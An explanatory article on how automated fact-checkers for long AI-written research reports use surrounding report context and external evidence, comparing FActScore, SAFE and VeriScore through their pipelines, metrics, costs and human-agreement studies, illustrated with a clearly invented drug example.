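# Whole-report context and narrow windows in fact-checking long generated reports

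## What a fact-checker needs to know about the rest of the report

A deep research report is a long, cited document that an AI system writes after searching the web and combining what it finds in many sources. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the systems that write such reports from "deep search" agents, which look for specific facts. Both choose from the same few actions: sending a query to a search engine, opening a page, or stopping. A deep research agent uses these actions to gather documents and then writes an analysis based on them. Its typical errors are therefore in synthesis, such as overlooking a conflict between two sources or filling a gap with text that no source supports.

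For *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025) collected 100 reports from each of four commercial systems. Average length ranged from about 1,200 tokens (word pieces) for Perplexity to about 9,200 for Gemini. The average OpenAI report contained 109 pairings of a claim with a cited source. In this field, a claim is a statement that evidence could show to be true or false. In a pilot study for *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues found that one report can contain hundreds of claims and that checking a single hard one by hand can take hours.

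Researchers have therefore built programs that use language models to do the checking. Most of these programs test one claim at a time, and their designers have to decide how much of the surrounding report the model should read. Some give it a single sentence and others the full text. The decision matters because a sentence late in a report often depends on something established much earlier.

### The steps of a check

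Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, call the common fact-checking strategy "decompose-then-verify". The system first extracts a list of claims from the report's sentences. Many systems split sentences further into atomic claims, each holding one piece of information, so that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" becomes one claim about each state. The system then retrieves evidence for each claim, either from the sources the report cites or from a web search. In verification, a language model compares the claim with the evidence and gives a verdict. Finally, the system combines the verdicts into a score, usually the share of claims that the evidence supports.

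*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) puts these steps in symbols. A decomposer turns a sentence *S* into subclaims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ, a retriever returns a set of evidence snippets *E*ᵢ for each subclaim *c*ᵢ, and a verifier reads *c*ᵢ and *E*ᵢ and assigns a label *y*ᵢ. The verifier is not given the report, so *c*ᵢ must already include whatever the claim needs from it. This is why the paper requires each subclaim to make sense in isolation. Rewriting a claim to do so is called decontextualisation. The alternative is to give the verifier some of the report as well.

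The meaning of a verdict also depends on where the evidence comes from. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) gives two reasons to look beyond the report's own citations: some claims appear in passages that have no citations, and a source can support a false claim. Huang and colleagues add that the cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked.

Fact-checkers usually choose among three verdicts. In Huang and colleagues' scheme, a sentence is supported if sources back every factual part of it and no equally credible source contradicts any part. It is contradictory if a reliable source refutes any part and no equally strong evidence backs that part. It is inconclusive if nothing refutes it but some part lacks adequate backing. For scoring, they merge contradictory and inconclusive into "unsupported", as many studies do, so an unsupported claim may be false or merely unproven.

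### Four jobs for the rest of the report

The following example is invented, including the drug. A report on a relapsing illness contains these sentences:

- Sentence 12: "This review concerns adults who relapsed at least twice in the past year."
- Sentence 31: "The newest treatment is zelmarin."
- Sentence 33: "A two-year trial compared it with a placebo [14]."
- Sentence 40: "The drug halved relapses in this group."

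Suppose a checker reads only sentences 37 to 41, and the other four sentences do not name the drug in sentence 40, describe the patients or cite a source. The checker can tell that sentence 40 claims a medicine reduces something by half and that the other four sentences do not contradict this, but not which drug or patients the sentence refers to, what source it relies on, or whether a distant passage gives a different figure.

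Those gaps can undermine the verdict in several ways. A search for a drug that halved relapses could return a trial of a different drug for a different illness, and the checker would then mark the claim as supported on irrelevant evidence. The checker might also find nothing usable and mark a true claim as unsupported. Or it might find the right trial, read that relapses fell by a fifth among all patients, and reject a claim that was only about patients with frequent relapses.

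**Identifying what a word refers to** is the most familiar of the four jobs. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "They will update the policy next year", in which the people, the policy and the year are all unclear. Their extraction program, Claimify, reads an adjustable number of sentences before and after the target. If the model predicts that readers would still not agree on one interpretation, Claimify labels the sentence "Cannot be disambiguated" and extracts nothing from it. A similarly cautious extractor, given only sentences 37 to 41, would probably leave the relapse claim unchecked. But some vague references are harmless. "The court" is clear in a sentence about halting the Florida recount and securing Bush's presidency, because only one court fits.

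**Restoring conditions** is harder, because a claim that has lost them can still look complete. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) uses the statement that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. An extractor that aims for the smallest possible claims can produce "France has a population of 64.5 million", which omits both the date and the territory. But if the extractor keeps everything in one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim count as unsupported, even if the population figure is right. The conditions in this example are in the same sentence as the figure, whereas in the relapse example they are 28 sentences away, so an extractor with a short window cannot keep them.

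Metropolitansky and Larson propose treating missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict. To test this, they write a second version of the claim with as much context as possible, retrieve evidence separately for each version, and compare the verdicts. For example, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" comes from a sentence about a podcast episode on electric vehicles. Without that context, a checker might find Smith opposing regulation of AI or healthcare and wrongly call the claim false. Metropolitansky and Larson also note that matching verdicts can hide a mistake. The claim that Miller "has been described as an architect" comes from a sentence about Stephen Miller and immigration policy. Both versions could be judged true, even if the evidence for the short one came from a page about a different man who designs buildings.

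**Finding a citation given elsewhere** matters because writers do not repeat a reference after every sentence. In *DEER*, a benchmark for expert-level reports, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined claims that needed outside evidence and had a source somewhere in the report. Only 62.5% of these claims had their own citation. The rest relied on a citation in another sentence, as when a report cites a source for the efficiency of a solar cell and then explains the improvement without citing anything. In a method called back-tracking, a model identifies the earlier sentence on which such a claim depends and uses that sentence's citation. Han and colleagues estimate that this makes about 91% of the claims checkable. The citation is only a candidate, since the verifier must still confirm that the source supports the claim. In the relapse example, the candidate is source 14, which is cited seven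 sentences earlier, outside the window.

**Exposing conflicts between distant passages** differs from the other jobs because no single sentence is at fault. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes a generated report on China's nine social strata. The report puts 1% of households in the second stratum, 10% in the third, 45% in the fourth and about 25% in the sixth to ninth combined. It also puts about 80 million households in the fifth, which is another 25% by the report's own arithmetic. These shares add up to about 106%, even without the first stratum. Each figure is plausible alone, so a program that checked them one by one could pass them all.

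Internal consistency is still separate from truth. *TVIR* (2026) instructs a judge model to count a report's contradictions and ignore whether its statements are true. If sentence 75 of the relapse report put the reduction at a third for the same patients and period, a checker with the full text could notice that the two figures cannot both be right, but it would need the trial to learn which one was wrong.

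### Report context and evidence context

The same limit applies to the other three jobs. Sentences 12, 31 and 33 clarify what sentence 40 means and where to look, but they give no reason to believe it. *CompareDR* (2026) includes this rule in its verification prompt: "Original report is not external evidence." A checker therefore reads two kinds of text, and its designers can vary the amount of each. Report context is the text it reads from the report besides the sentence being checked, ranging from a few sentences (a narrow window) to the full text (whole-report context). Evidence context is the text it reads from outside sources, ranging from a search engine's snippets to whole documents.

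| | Evidence: search snippets | Evidence: whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Report: narrow window** | A: unclear claim, thin evidence | B: unclear claim, full evidence |
| **Report: full text** | C: clear claim, thin evidence | D: clear claim, full evidence |

Let each letter also stand for the accuracy of a checker in that cell. Moving from A to D changes both kinds of context, and the total gain splits into two parts:

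D − A = (C − A) + (D − C)

The first part is the effect of reading more of the report, and the second is the effect of reading more of the evidence. Measuring only A and D gives the sum of these effects but not the size of either one. A gain of ten points could come entirely from the additional evidence, or the longer report context could have lowered the score by a few points while the additional evidence raised it by more.

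Published comparisons often change both the report context and the evidence at once. VeriScore reads a window of a few sentences and judges claims from search snippets, whereas DeepFact-Eval reads the whole report before checking each sentence and also retrieves and summarises full documents. Their search procedures differ too, so the gap between their scores cannot be attributed to report context. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of evidence more cleanly by comparing two versions of its checker that differ only in the evidence they use. One reads the top ten search snippets, and the other extracts the full text of five pages and selects the five most relevant passages.

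Even a clean result from one row may not hold in the other, because the two effects can depend on each other. Knowing that sentence 40 concerns zelmarin and patients with frequent relapses may help very little if the checker reads only a snippet giving the trial's overall result, but it could decide the verdict if the checker has the full paper, with its results for each group of patients. In that case D − B would be much larger than C − A, and only a study covering all four cells would show the difference.

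### Scoring the checker

Researchers measure how well a checker works by comparing its verdicts with reference labels, usually from human experts. The counts below are invented and cover 100 claims.

| | Experts: supported | Experts: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Checker: supported** | 36 | 12 | 48 |
| **Checker: unsupported** | 24 | 28 | 52 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the experts' labels, (36 + 28) / 100 or 64%. The other measures concern the supported class. Precision is the share of the checker's "supported" verdicts that are right, 36 / 48 or 75%. Recall is the share of truly supported claims that the checker marks as supported, 36 / 60 or 60%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 67%.

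Missing report context can lower either precision or recall. If the checker never finds source 14 and rejects a true statement about zelmarin, that adds to the 24 true claims wrongly rejected and lowers recall. If it accepts a false statement because a trial of another drug seems to match, that adds to the 12 false claims wrongly accepted and lowers precision. F1 alone can mislead. A program that marked all 100 claims as supported would catch no errors, yet it would have 60% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 75%, which is higher than the F1 of the checker in the table.

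The word "precision" has a second meaning in this literature. Liu and colleagues use it for the proportion of a text's extracted facts that evidence supports. A short answer can score well on that measure by making few claims, so some systems set a target number of facts, K, and also report recall and a combined F1@K. These measures all describe the text being checked, not the checker. In the table, the checker would give the report a score of 48%, while the experts would give it 60%. If the checker had wrongly accepted 24 claims instead of 12, both scores would have been 60%, even though 48 of its 100 verdicts would have been wrong.

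## FActScore and SAFE, which take claims from one sentence at a time

Wang and colleagues credit FActScore as the first method to fact-check long texts by checking atomic claims. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) built it for short biographies, which averaged 111 to 155 words depending on the system that wrote them. SAFE, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, extended the approach to any subject that Google Search covers. Both extract claims from one sentence at a time, but only SAFE then uses the rest of the text to work out what each claim refers to.

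### How FActScore works

Min and colleagues call atomic claims "atomic facts". They chose this unit because a single sentence often contains both true and false claims. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and about 40% of the sentences combined supported and unsupported facts.

In the extraction step, the program splits a biography into sentences and sends each one, alone, to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022. The prompt includes worked examples that leave pronouns in place, as in the fact "He made his acting debut in The Moon is the Sun's Dream." Another example sentence describes the astronaut Michael Collins as "back-up Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission". One of the facts listed under it is "He served as the Command Module Pilot for the Gemini 7 mission", which omits "back-up" and so changes the claim.

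For evidence, the program uses a copy of English Wikipedia from April 2023, cut into passages of up to 256 tokens. It retrieves five passages for each fact, all from the page about the person in the biography. It then gives a language model the passages, the fact and the question "True or False?", but not the original sentence or the rest of the biography. Min and colleagues tried both ChatGPT and a small version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, as the verifier. They also tried adding a second test, which hides each token of the fact in turn and estimates from Wikipedia text how likely that token is. In this variant, a fact counts as supported only if it passes both.

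If *A* is the list of atomic facts in a response *y*, and *C* is the knowledge source, the score of one response is:

*f*(*y*) = (number of facts in *A* that *C* supports) / (number of facts in *A*)

The score of a model *M* is the average over all the prompts *x* that it answers:

FActScore(*M*) = E[ *f*(*M*(*x*)) | *M* responds to *x* ]

Refusals therefore do not count against a model. The definition assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a deep research report that weighs conflicting studies does not. Min and colleagues rule out using the score where facts are debatable or sources often conflict.

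### How close it came to human judgement

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages and hired freelance fact-checkers to label every fact. By these labels, InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and the search engine PerplexityAI 71.5%. Two people labelled each text in a tenth of the sample and agreed on 96%, 90% and 88% of the facts for the three systems respectively.

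The human annotators had more of the text than the program did. They first skimmed the whole biography and were instructed to interpret each fact in light of its sentence. One example in the instructions is a sentence claiming that Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry while at the Sorbonne. An annotator should accept the fact "Marie Curie was in Sorbonne University" only if she was there when she won, whereas the program's verifier would receive that fact without any mention of the prize.

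The best-known result is an error rate below 2%, but this is the gap between the program's score for a system and the human score, not the share of wrong verdicts. LLaMA with the second test gave ChatGPT's biographies 58.7%, 0.4 points from the human figure. With ChatGPT as the verifier, the gap was 6.8 points. Yet ChatGPT was better at judging individual facts. Its F1 for finding unsupported facts in those biographies was 80.2%, against 70.5% for LLaMA with the second test. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly accepting false facts, which raised the scores it gave, whereas LLaMA's mistakes in the two directions roughly cancelled out. The best verifier also varied with the text. LLaMA with the second test was 9.9 points off on PerplexityAI's biographies.

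Min and colleagues also tested the effect of evidence by giving ChatGPT the same atomic facts with and without the Wikipedia passages. The passages raised F1 for unsupported facts from 40.0% to 87.5% on InstructGPT's biographies and from 25.4% to 80.2% on ChatGPT's.

There was no matching test of report context, but an analysis of 30 wrong verdicts gives a rough idea of how much it matters. In 70% of them, the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, irrelevant passages misled the verifier. Only two of the 30 (7%) came from facts that depended on their context.

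### Why biographies need so little context

FActScore can leave "he" unresolved because the user asks for a biography of a named person and the program searches only that person's page. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which FActScore extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The verifier only has to look for the film on Flaherty's page, but in a search of the whole web, "his" could refer to anyone who worked on the film.

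Even in biographies, the arrangement fails when a fact is about something other than the main subject. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, describe another fact from a Flaherty biography, that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. Flaherty's page does not mention this, so FActScore marks it as unsupported, although the film's page confirms it. If the extracted fact is only "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford", the verifier also cannot tell which film it is about. Solving both problems requires a wider search as well as the film's name.

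Missing context may also matter more in biographies than two errors in 30 suggest. In *DnDScore*, Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) split biographies by 12 language models into claims and scored them with FActScore's LLaMA verifier. The average score was 33.0%, and it rose to 46.0% when they rewrote the same claims to include the missing context. The rewriting changed many verdicts, but it is unclear how many of the changes were corrections because the rewritten claims had no human labels. Some rewrites also added true facts that were easy for the verifier to match. For example, "He gained recognition in the mid-1990s" became a claim about "Liam Neeson, the actor from Northern Ireland".

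Min and colleagues ran one small test on text other than biographies, using ChatGPT's summaries of ten research papers. The program's score for these summaries was 7.4 points higher than the score based on human labels. Here too, each prompt named the subject of the text.

### SAFE reads the response to repair the claims

*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) introduced SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, along with LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics, and the F1@K measure. SAFE uses Google Search instead of the Wikipedia page, so it can't rely on the evidence to identify the subject.

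According to Song and colleagues, SAFE extracts claims with FActScore's prompt, including its biographical examples, and adds only a short task description. The steps after extraction are new. For each claim, a model reads the response and replaces vague references, so that "his notable film credits" would become "Lanny Flaherty's notable film credits". In another call that also includes the response, a model decides whether the claim is relevant to the user's question. The program then writes and runs search queries one after another, five by default, and a model judges the claim against the results.

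| Step | What FActScore reads | What SAFE reads |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | One sentence | One sentence |
| Revision | No such step | The claim and the full response |
| Relevance check | No such step | The claim, the question and the full response |
| Evidence | Five passages from the subject's Wikipedia page | Results of five Google searches |
| Verification | The claim and the passages | The revised claim and the search results |

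SAFE therefore has whole-report context when it revises a claim and when it checks the claim's relevance, but not when it judges the claim. The verifier gets nothing from the response except the revised claim. If the revision picks the wrong person or misses a condition, no later step can correct it.

### Agreement with human annotators

SAFE's verdicts matched human ratings on 72% of roughly 16,000 facts, according to VentureBeat's *Google DeepMind unveils superhuman AI system that excels in fact checking*. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. Wei and colleagues called this performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, objected that the word might only mean "better than an underpaid crowd worker".

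The objection is partly fair. Song and colleagues note that SAFE's developers tested its accuracy only on FActScore's biographies, which suggests that the human ratings came from Min and colleagues' freelancers. Those freelancers advertised fact-checking as their expertise, passed a two-hour qualification test and earned $15 to $25 an hour. But they had to mark a fact as unsupported if Wikipedia did not contain it, whereas SAFE could search the web. Some of the disagreements would therefore reflect differences in the evidence allowed rather than in the quality of judgement. Min and colleagues checked 30 facts about lesser-known people that the annotators had rejected and found support for three elsewhere on the web.

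Zhao, Liu and colleagues removed this handicap in a later test. Three annotators with full internet access labelled 786 facts from biographies. SAFE agreed with the majority label on 84.5% of the facts and FActScore on 70.0%. The 14.5-point gap reflects two differences, since SAFE both repairs the claims and searches more widely. Zhao, Liu and colleagues attribute FActScore's lower result mainly to its reliance on a single page.

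The results of their own program, BAFE, give some support to that explanation. BAFE first checks each unrevised fact against a Wikipedia page, and only the facts that fail go through a revision step and a single Google search. It reached 89.3% agreement, better than SAFE, so rewriting every claim seems unnecessary, at least for biographies. However, BAFE also uses different evidence and fewer searches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the revision step.

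### What the revision step costs

Human labelling cost Min and colleagues about $4 per biography. VentureBeat reported that SAFE was about 20 times cheaper than human annotators, and that ratio would put it at roughly 20 cents. In the test by Zhao, Liu and colleagues, SAFE cost 49 cents and took almost 29 minutes per response when the calls ran one after another. FActScore cost two cents and took 40 seconds.

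Song and colleagues measured a similar delay, 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4 and no parallel calls. They also estimated that the prompt templates for revision and relevance checking cost about $1.70 per 100 claims, not counting the claim and response text added to them. At that rate, the templates alone would cost about 60 cents for a biography with 35 facts, three times the total that VentureBeat's comparison implies. The model's price probably explains much of the difference.

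With its default settings, SAFE makes eight model calls per claim: one to revise the claim, one to check its relevance, five to write search queries and one to give the verdict. Only the revision and relevance calls include the full response, so they get longer as the response does. For a 150-word biography with 35 claims, sending the text to the model 70 times takes little compute. A report of 9,200 tokens with 300 claims would require about 2.8 million input tokens for revision and as many again for the relevance check.

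The relevance check causes a different problem by discarding claims worth checking. Wei and colleagues justified it with the example of a model that mentions the Nile is in Egypt when asked about the Eiffel Tower. Song and colleagues never saw a model do this. They ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that it dropped 11% of 211 claims. Of the dropped claims, 58%, or about 13, were relevant. The rest were tautologies or not claims at all, so the extractor should not have produced them.

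One of the lost claims gave the construction dates of Castello Maniace, a castle in Sicily. The user had asked what the most beautifully decorated castles looked like inside, and the response offered this one as a beautiful example. The claim looks irrelevant only if you ignore the part of the response that explains why it mentions the castle.

These problems led Song and colleagues to build VeriScore, which reads a few neighbouring sentences when it extracts claims and needs no separate revision step. Their annotators strongly preferred its claims to SAFE's.

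### The relapse report in both programs

Sentence 40 of the invented report on a relapsing illness reads, "The drug halved relapses in this group." FActScore would extract something close to the full sentence, with "the drug" and "this group" unresolved. It would then need a page to search. The page for the report's subject, the illness, may describe a dozen drugs, so FActScore could check the claim against the wrong one. Supplying the page for zelmarin instead would settle which drug the sentence means, but not which patients.

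SAFE would do better, because its revision step could find zelmarin in sentence 31 and the patients in sentence 12. A good revision would read "Zelmarin halved relapses in adults who had relapsed at least twice in the past year." But the words "this group" help the model notice that something is missing. If the sentence had been "Zelmarin halved relapses", a step designed to replace vague references might leave it alone, because it contains none. SAFE would then search Google for the claim without its condition, and a snippet reporting that relapses fell by a fifth among all patients would seem to refute it.

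SAFE would also search the web without regard to source 14, the trial the report cites in sentence 33. Neither program compares claims with one another, so both would miss a conflicting figure in sentence 75.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2023 and 2024 come from writer and checker models that are long outdated. The methods remain in use, mainly as baselines and sources of test questions. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of FActScore, keeps the original's two steps and three assumptions.

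In August 2026, Wang and colleagues tested SAFE as a baseline for ElementCheck, using only GPT-4o-mini because of the expense. Averaged over three datasets, SAFE gave a verdict on 96.4% of the human-labelled sentences. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported and on unsupported sentences, was 53.5%, where guessing would give 50%. On the dataset of general long answers, it produced 94 claims and made 125 model calls per response. The scoring may have penalized SAFE for splitting text so finely, since one failed claim made a whole sentence count as unsupported. SAFE also ran only about one search per claim in this test, instead of its default of five.

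OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) uses prompts from FActScore and LongFact but grades the answers with the company's o3 model. The model reads the whole response before listing its claims. It then checks them in batches of ten, using a web browser, the original prompt and the full response. Under its instructions, a claim does not count as an error if the evidence contradicts the extracted wording but not the response itself. Neither FActScore nor SAFE can make that correction, because their verifiers never see the response.

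On the FActScore prompts, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.0% and o3 had 5.7%, according to OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* chart. Without web access, the rates were 3.7% and 24.2% (OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* chart). In 2023, Min and colleagues' human annotators found that about 42% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies lacked support. The newer models are clearly more accurate, but the figures do not measure how much more, because the rules for counting an error also changed.

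## VeriScore and its window of a few sentences

Song and colleagues built two versions of VeriScore, and both resolve vague references during extraction. One prompts a commercial model with a few sentences of the response at a time. The other uses small open models trained for the task, and its extractor receives the whole response. Only the prompted version therefore has a narrow window.

### Verifiable claims

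FActScore and SAFE try to turn every sentence into claims, including jokes and advice. If a response compares betacyanin, a plant pigment, to a superhero's cape, a program that extracts everything may find no evidence of the resemblance and lower the score. Song and colleagues wanted only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of one event or state with the details that identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." describes an event, and "Westborough is a town in Worcester, MA" describes a state.

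VeriScore treats the founder, the year and the place in the first example as one claim. Its verifier must find support for all three parts and no evidence against any of them, so one wrong detail makes the whole claim fail, as in the example of France's population.

The extraction prompt also excludes opinions, personal experiences, hypotheticals and fiction. To check that this worked, Song and colleagues counted the claims that GPT-4 extracted from different kinds of text. It extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from continuations of non-fiction books and 2.08 from biographies, but only 0.03 from short stories.

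### What the prompted version reads

The prompted extractor handles one sentence per call. GPT-4 receives that sentence between two markers, with up to three sentences before it and at most one after. The instructions tell the model to take claims only from the marked sentence and to use the others to work out what pronouns and phrases such as "the victims" refer to. Each claim must make sense without further context and should use names where possible.

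Song and colleagues noticed that writers often assume readers remember the question, or the start of a long passage, and stop using full names. If the text answers a question, VeriScore adds the question before the window. For other texts, it adds the first sentence of the paragraph, but only if the paragraph has more than five sentences. A deep research report normally answers a user's request, so VeriScore would add the request to every window but not the paragraph's opening sentence.

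One worked example in the prompt is about a basketball player whom the text calls only "Garnett". The marked sentence quotes him as saying "you can't get your youth back" and then speculates about how NBA history might have gone. The example's answer drops the speculation and gives one claim, that Kevin Garnett said those words. "Kevin" appears nowhere in the example's text, so the model has to supply it from its training data, which it can do for a famous athlete but would not be able to do for a new drug that the report named twenty sentences earlier.

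### What the fine-tuned version reads

To make VeriScore cheaper, Song and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to extract claims and Llama 3 8B to verify them. The extractor still works on one marked sentence at a time, but it receives the user's prompt and the full response. *VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes VeriScore in the same way and explains that the full response is included to help the extractor make each claim self-contained. Mohit Iyyer is an author of both papers.

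| | Prompted version | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B |
| Sentences handled per call | One | One |
| Report context for extraction | Up to three sentences before and one after, plus the question or sometimes the paragraph's first sentence | The full response, plus the prompt |
| Verifier | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
| What the verifier reads | The claim and up to ten search results | The claim and up to ten search results |

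The extractor may not use the full response, even though it receives it as input. Song and colleagues trained Mistral on about 94,600 examples whose target claims came from GPT-4, which saw only the narrow window around the marked sentence. If a name appeared only outside that window, GPT-4's claim would usually have lacked it, even though Mistral's input included it. The training may therefore have taught Mistral to ignore distant text.

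Song and colleagues compared the two extractors on 300 sentences and found identical output for about 44%. Two of them judged the other 169 pairs and rated GPT-4 slightly better overall. Mistral sometimes dropped small words, such as "summarily" in a claim about "summarily laying off workers", and sometimes extracted claims from text after the marked sentence. The extractors differ in both model and context, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the longer context.

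### From claim to verdict

Both versions use the claim as the Google search query. The verifier then receives the claim and up to ten results, each with a title, a snippet and a link, but not the linked pages or the rest of the response. The wording of the claim therefore affects both the search and the verifier's judgement.

Song and colleagues wrote one verification prompt with three labels. It instructs the model to choose "inconclusive" if a claim mentions "the approach" or "Emily" without making clear which approach or which Emily it means. The final score counts inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a true claim with a vague reference can lower the response's score.

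The score is F1@K, which Song and colleagues took from SAFE. If *C* is the set of extracted claims and *S* is the number that the evidence supports, then:

*P* = *S* / |*C*|

*R* = min(*S* / *K*, 1)

F1@K = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A response with no supported claims scores zero. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims per response across all models for the same kind of prompt. *K* was 21 for ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

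Suppose a response to one of these questions contains 20 claims and the evidence supports 14. Precision is 14 / 20 or 70%, recall is 14 / 21 or 67%, and F1@K is 68%. If three of the six rejected claims were true and failed only because the extractor lacked report context and dropped a name, correcting them would raise precision to 85%, recall to 81% and F1@K to 83%.

A longer response can score higher despite being less accurate. A second response with 40 claims, of which 24 are supported, has a precision of 60% but a recall of 100%. Its F1@K is therefore 75%, higher than the 68% of the shorter, more accurate response. Song and colleagues saw this on a set of short questions where *K* was 4. GPT-4o had a slightly higher share of supported claims than Claude 3 Haiku (74.7% against 72.7%), but it wrote shorter answers and scored 58.2 against Haiku's 77.9.

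### What the human studies tested

In the first study, Song and colleagues showed three annotators 120 texts, each with two lists of claims, one from the prompted version of VeriScore and one from SAFE. The texts came from eight sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and short stories. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in 26 of 360 judgements, and found the choice difficult in 19 of those. All three agreed on 99 texts, and their kappa was 0.77, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

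This result does not support a short window, because the annotators' complaints had little to do with how many sentences the extractor read. The annotators had to choose the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. They complained that SAFE extracted opinions such as "I am 1000% better", trivia such as "3.2 is a number", and four overlapping claims about whether Longwood House was a place, a museum and one of the best in the world. SAFE had more report context than VeriScore, since its revision step reads the whole response.

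Song and colleagues cut every text to 300 words, which made the task easier for both methods because a window of five sentences could cover a large part of each text. They also left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. This made SAFE's task harder, since the check would probably have removed some of the tautologies and non-claims.

The second study tested verification. Annotators compared 320 claims extracted by GPT-4 with their search results:

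| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive | 135 | 42.2% |

Almost all the unsupported claims were therefore unproven rather than refuted. Three people labelled 50 of the claims and agreed completely on 82% of them, so careless annotation was not the main reason for the large inconclusive share. Some claims, such as "Martha had passed away", had lost their context. For others, the snippets confirmed the parts of the claim but not the connection between them.

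Song and colleagues investigated 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand, which gives a rough idea of whether more report context or more evidence would have helped. Two claims were too vague to check. One of these, about archaeologists who found Roman weapons near the Colosseum "on a sweltering summer afternoon", sounds like fiction and might have been uncheckable even with the full text. Opening the web pages behind the snippets settled one claim, about a feature of Google's Angular software. For the other 12, further searching produced only one weak contradiction. Reading longer evidence from the same search helped little here, but 15 claims are too few to say much about reports in general.

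### Claims that are hard to split or check

Claims outside biographies also tend to be longer. Song and colleagues sampled 200 of FActScore's claims, which averaged 7 words, and 200 that GPT-4 extracted from answers to ELI5 questions, which averaged 12. Some of the longer claims cannot be split without losing part of their meaning. One says that Chuck Norris's victory at a 1968 championship solidified his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A checker could confirm both the victory and the reputation without learning whether the victory solidified the reputation. For the same reason, it is unclear whether the sentence describes one event or several, and Song and colleagues accept that their definition of a verifiable claim is only a working one.

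Snippets are poorly suited to checking such claims. Song and colleagues examined 80 claims from GPT-4o's responses, half of them supported. The supported claims usually resembled sentences in an encyclopedia, which a snippet could match almost word for word. None of the unsupported claims had direct evidence against them. One was that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, and no snippet mentioned the tigers and the era together. Another was that Germany was keeping its competitive edge in a changing world, which would take many documents to assess. The system often cannot distinguish unsupported claims that are invented from those that are just hard to check.

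A few of the unsupported claims were also vague. One was that missiles travel through the atmosphere for most or all of their flight, with no indication of which type of missile. Another included the phrase "the demand for wood" with no indication of whose demand. Song and colleagues ran their benchmark with the fine-tuned models, so these claims probably came from the extractor that had the full response. If the missing details were in the response, that extractor left them out despite having access to them.

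### Time and money

Evaluating 400 GPT-4o responses with the prompted version cost $1,038, or about $2.60 each. The fine-tuned version avoids the fees for commercial models but is slow. Song and colleagues needed about four hours to extract claims from 400 responses on one GPU without parallel processing, and about two hours to verify 10,000 claims. They attributed the extraction time to processing each response one sentence at a time.

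Rajendhran and colleagues report that VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average response, which has 14 sentences and 23 claims. This involves 14 extraction calls, 23 searches and 23 verification calls, for a total of 60.

Doubling the length of a report roughly doubles the amount of text the prompted version has to process, because each call contains a few sentences plus a fixed set of instructions and examples. In the fine-tuned version, it doubles both the number of calls and the length of each one, so the total roughly quadruples. A report of 9,200 tokens might have 350 sentences, and sending the full text once for each sentence would take about 3.2 million input tokens, somewhat more than the estimate for SAFE's revision step. Such a report would also be far longer than the model-written responses in the extractor's fine-tuning data, which were limited to 1,000 tokens.

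### The relapse report in both versions

In the invented report, sentence 31 introduces zelmarin and sentence 33 reads, "A two-year trial compared it with a placebo [14]." The prompted version's window for sentence 33 runs from sentence 30 to sentence 34, so GPT-4 can replace "it" with "zelmarin".

For sentence 40, "The drug halved relapses in this group", the window runs from sentence 37 to 41. A user's request for a review of treatments for the illness would name the illness but not the drug or the patients. GPT-4 might then write the claim as "A drug for the illness halved relapses". The verifier might accept a trial of another drug as support if the search returned one, or it might reject the claim as too vague.

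The rule for texts without a question would do slightly better if sentence 31 opened the same paragraph, because the extractor would then have the name and could produce "Zelmarin halved relapses". It would still lack the condition in sentence 12, so the trial's overall result could wrongly count against the claim, as it could in SAFE.

The fine-tuned version has sentences 12 and 31 in its input, so it could write a complete claim that names both the drug and the patients, but it is uncertain whether it would, given its training data. Even if it did, the snippets might not cover this group of patients, and neither version opens source 14 to look for the figures.

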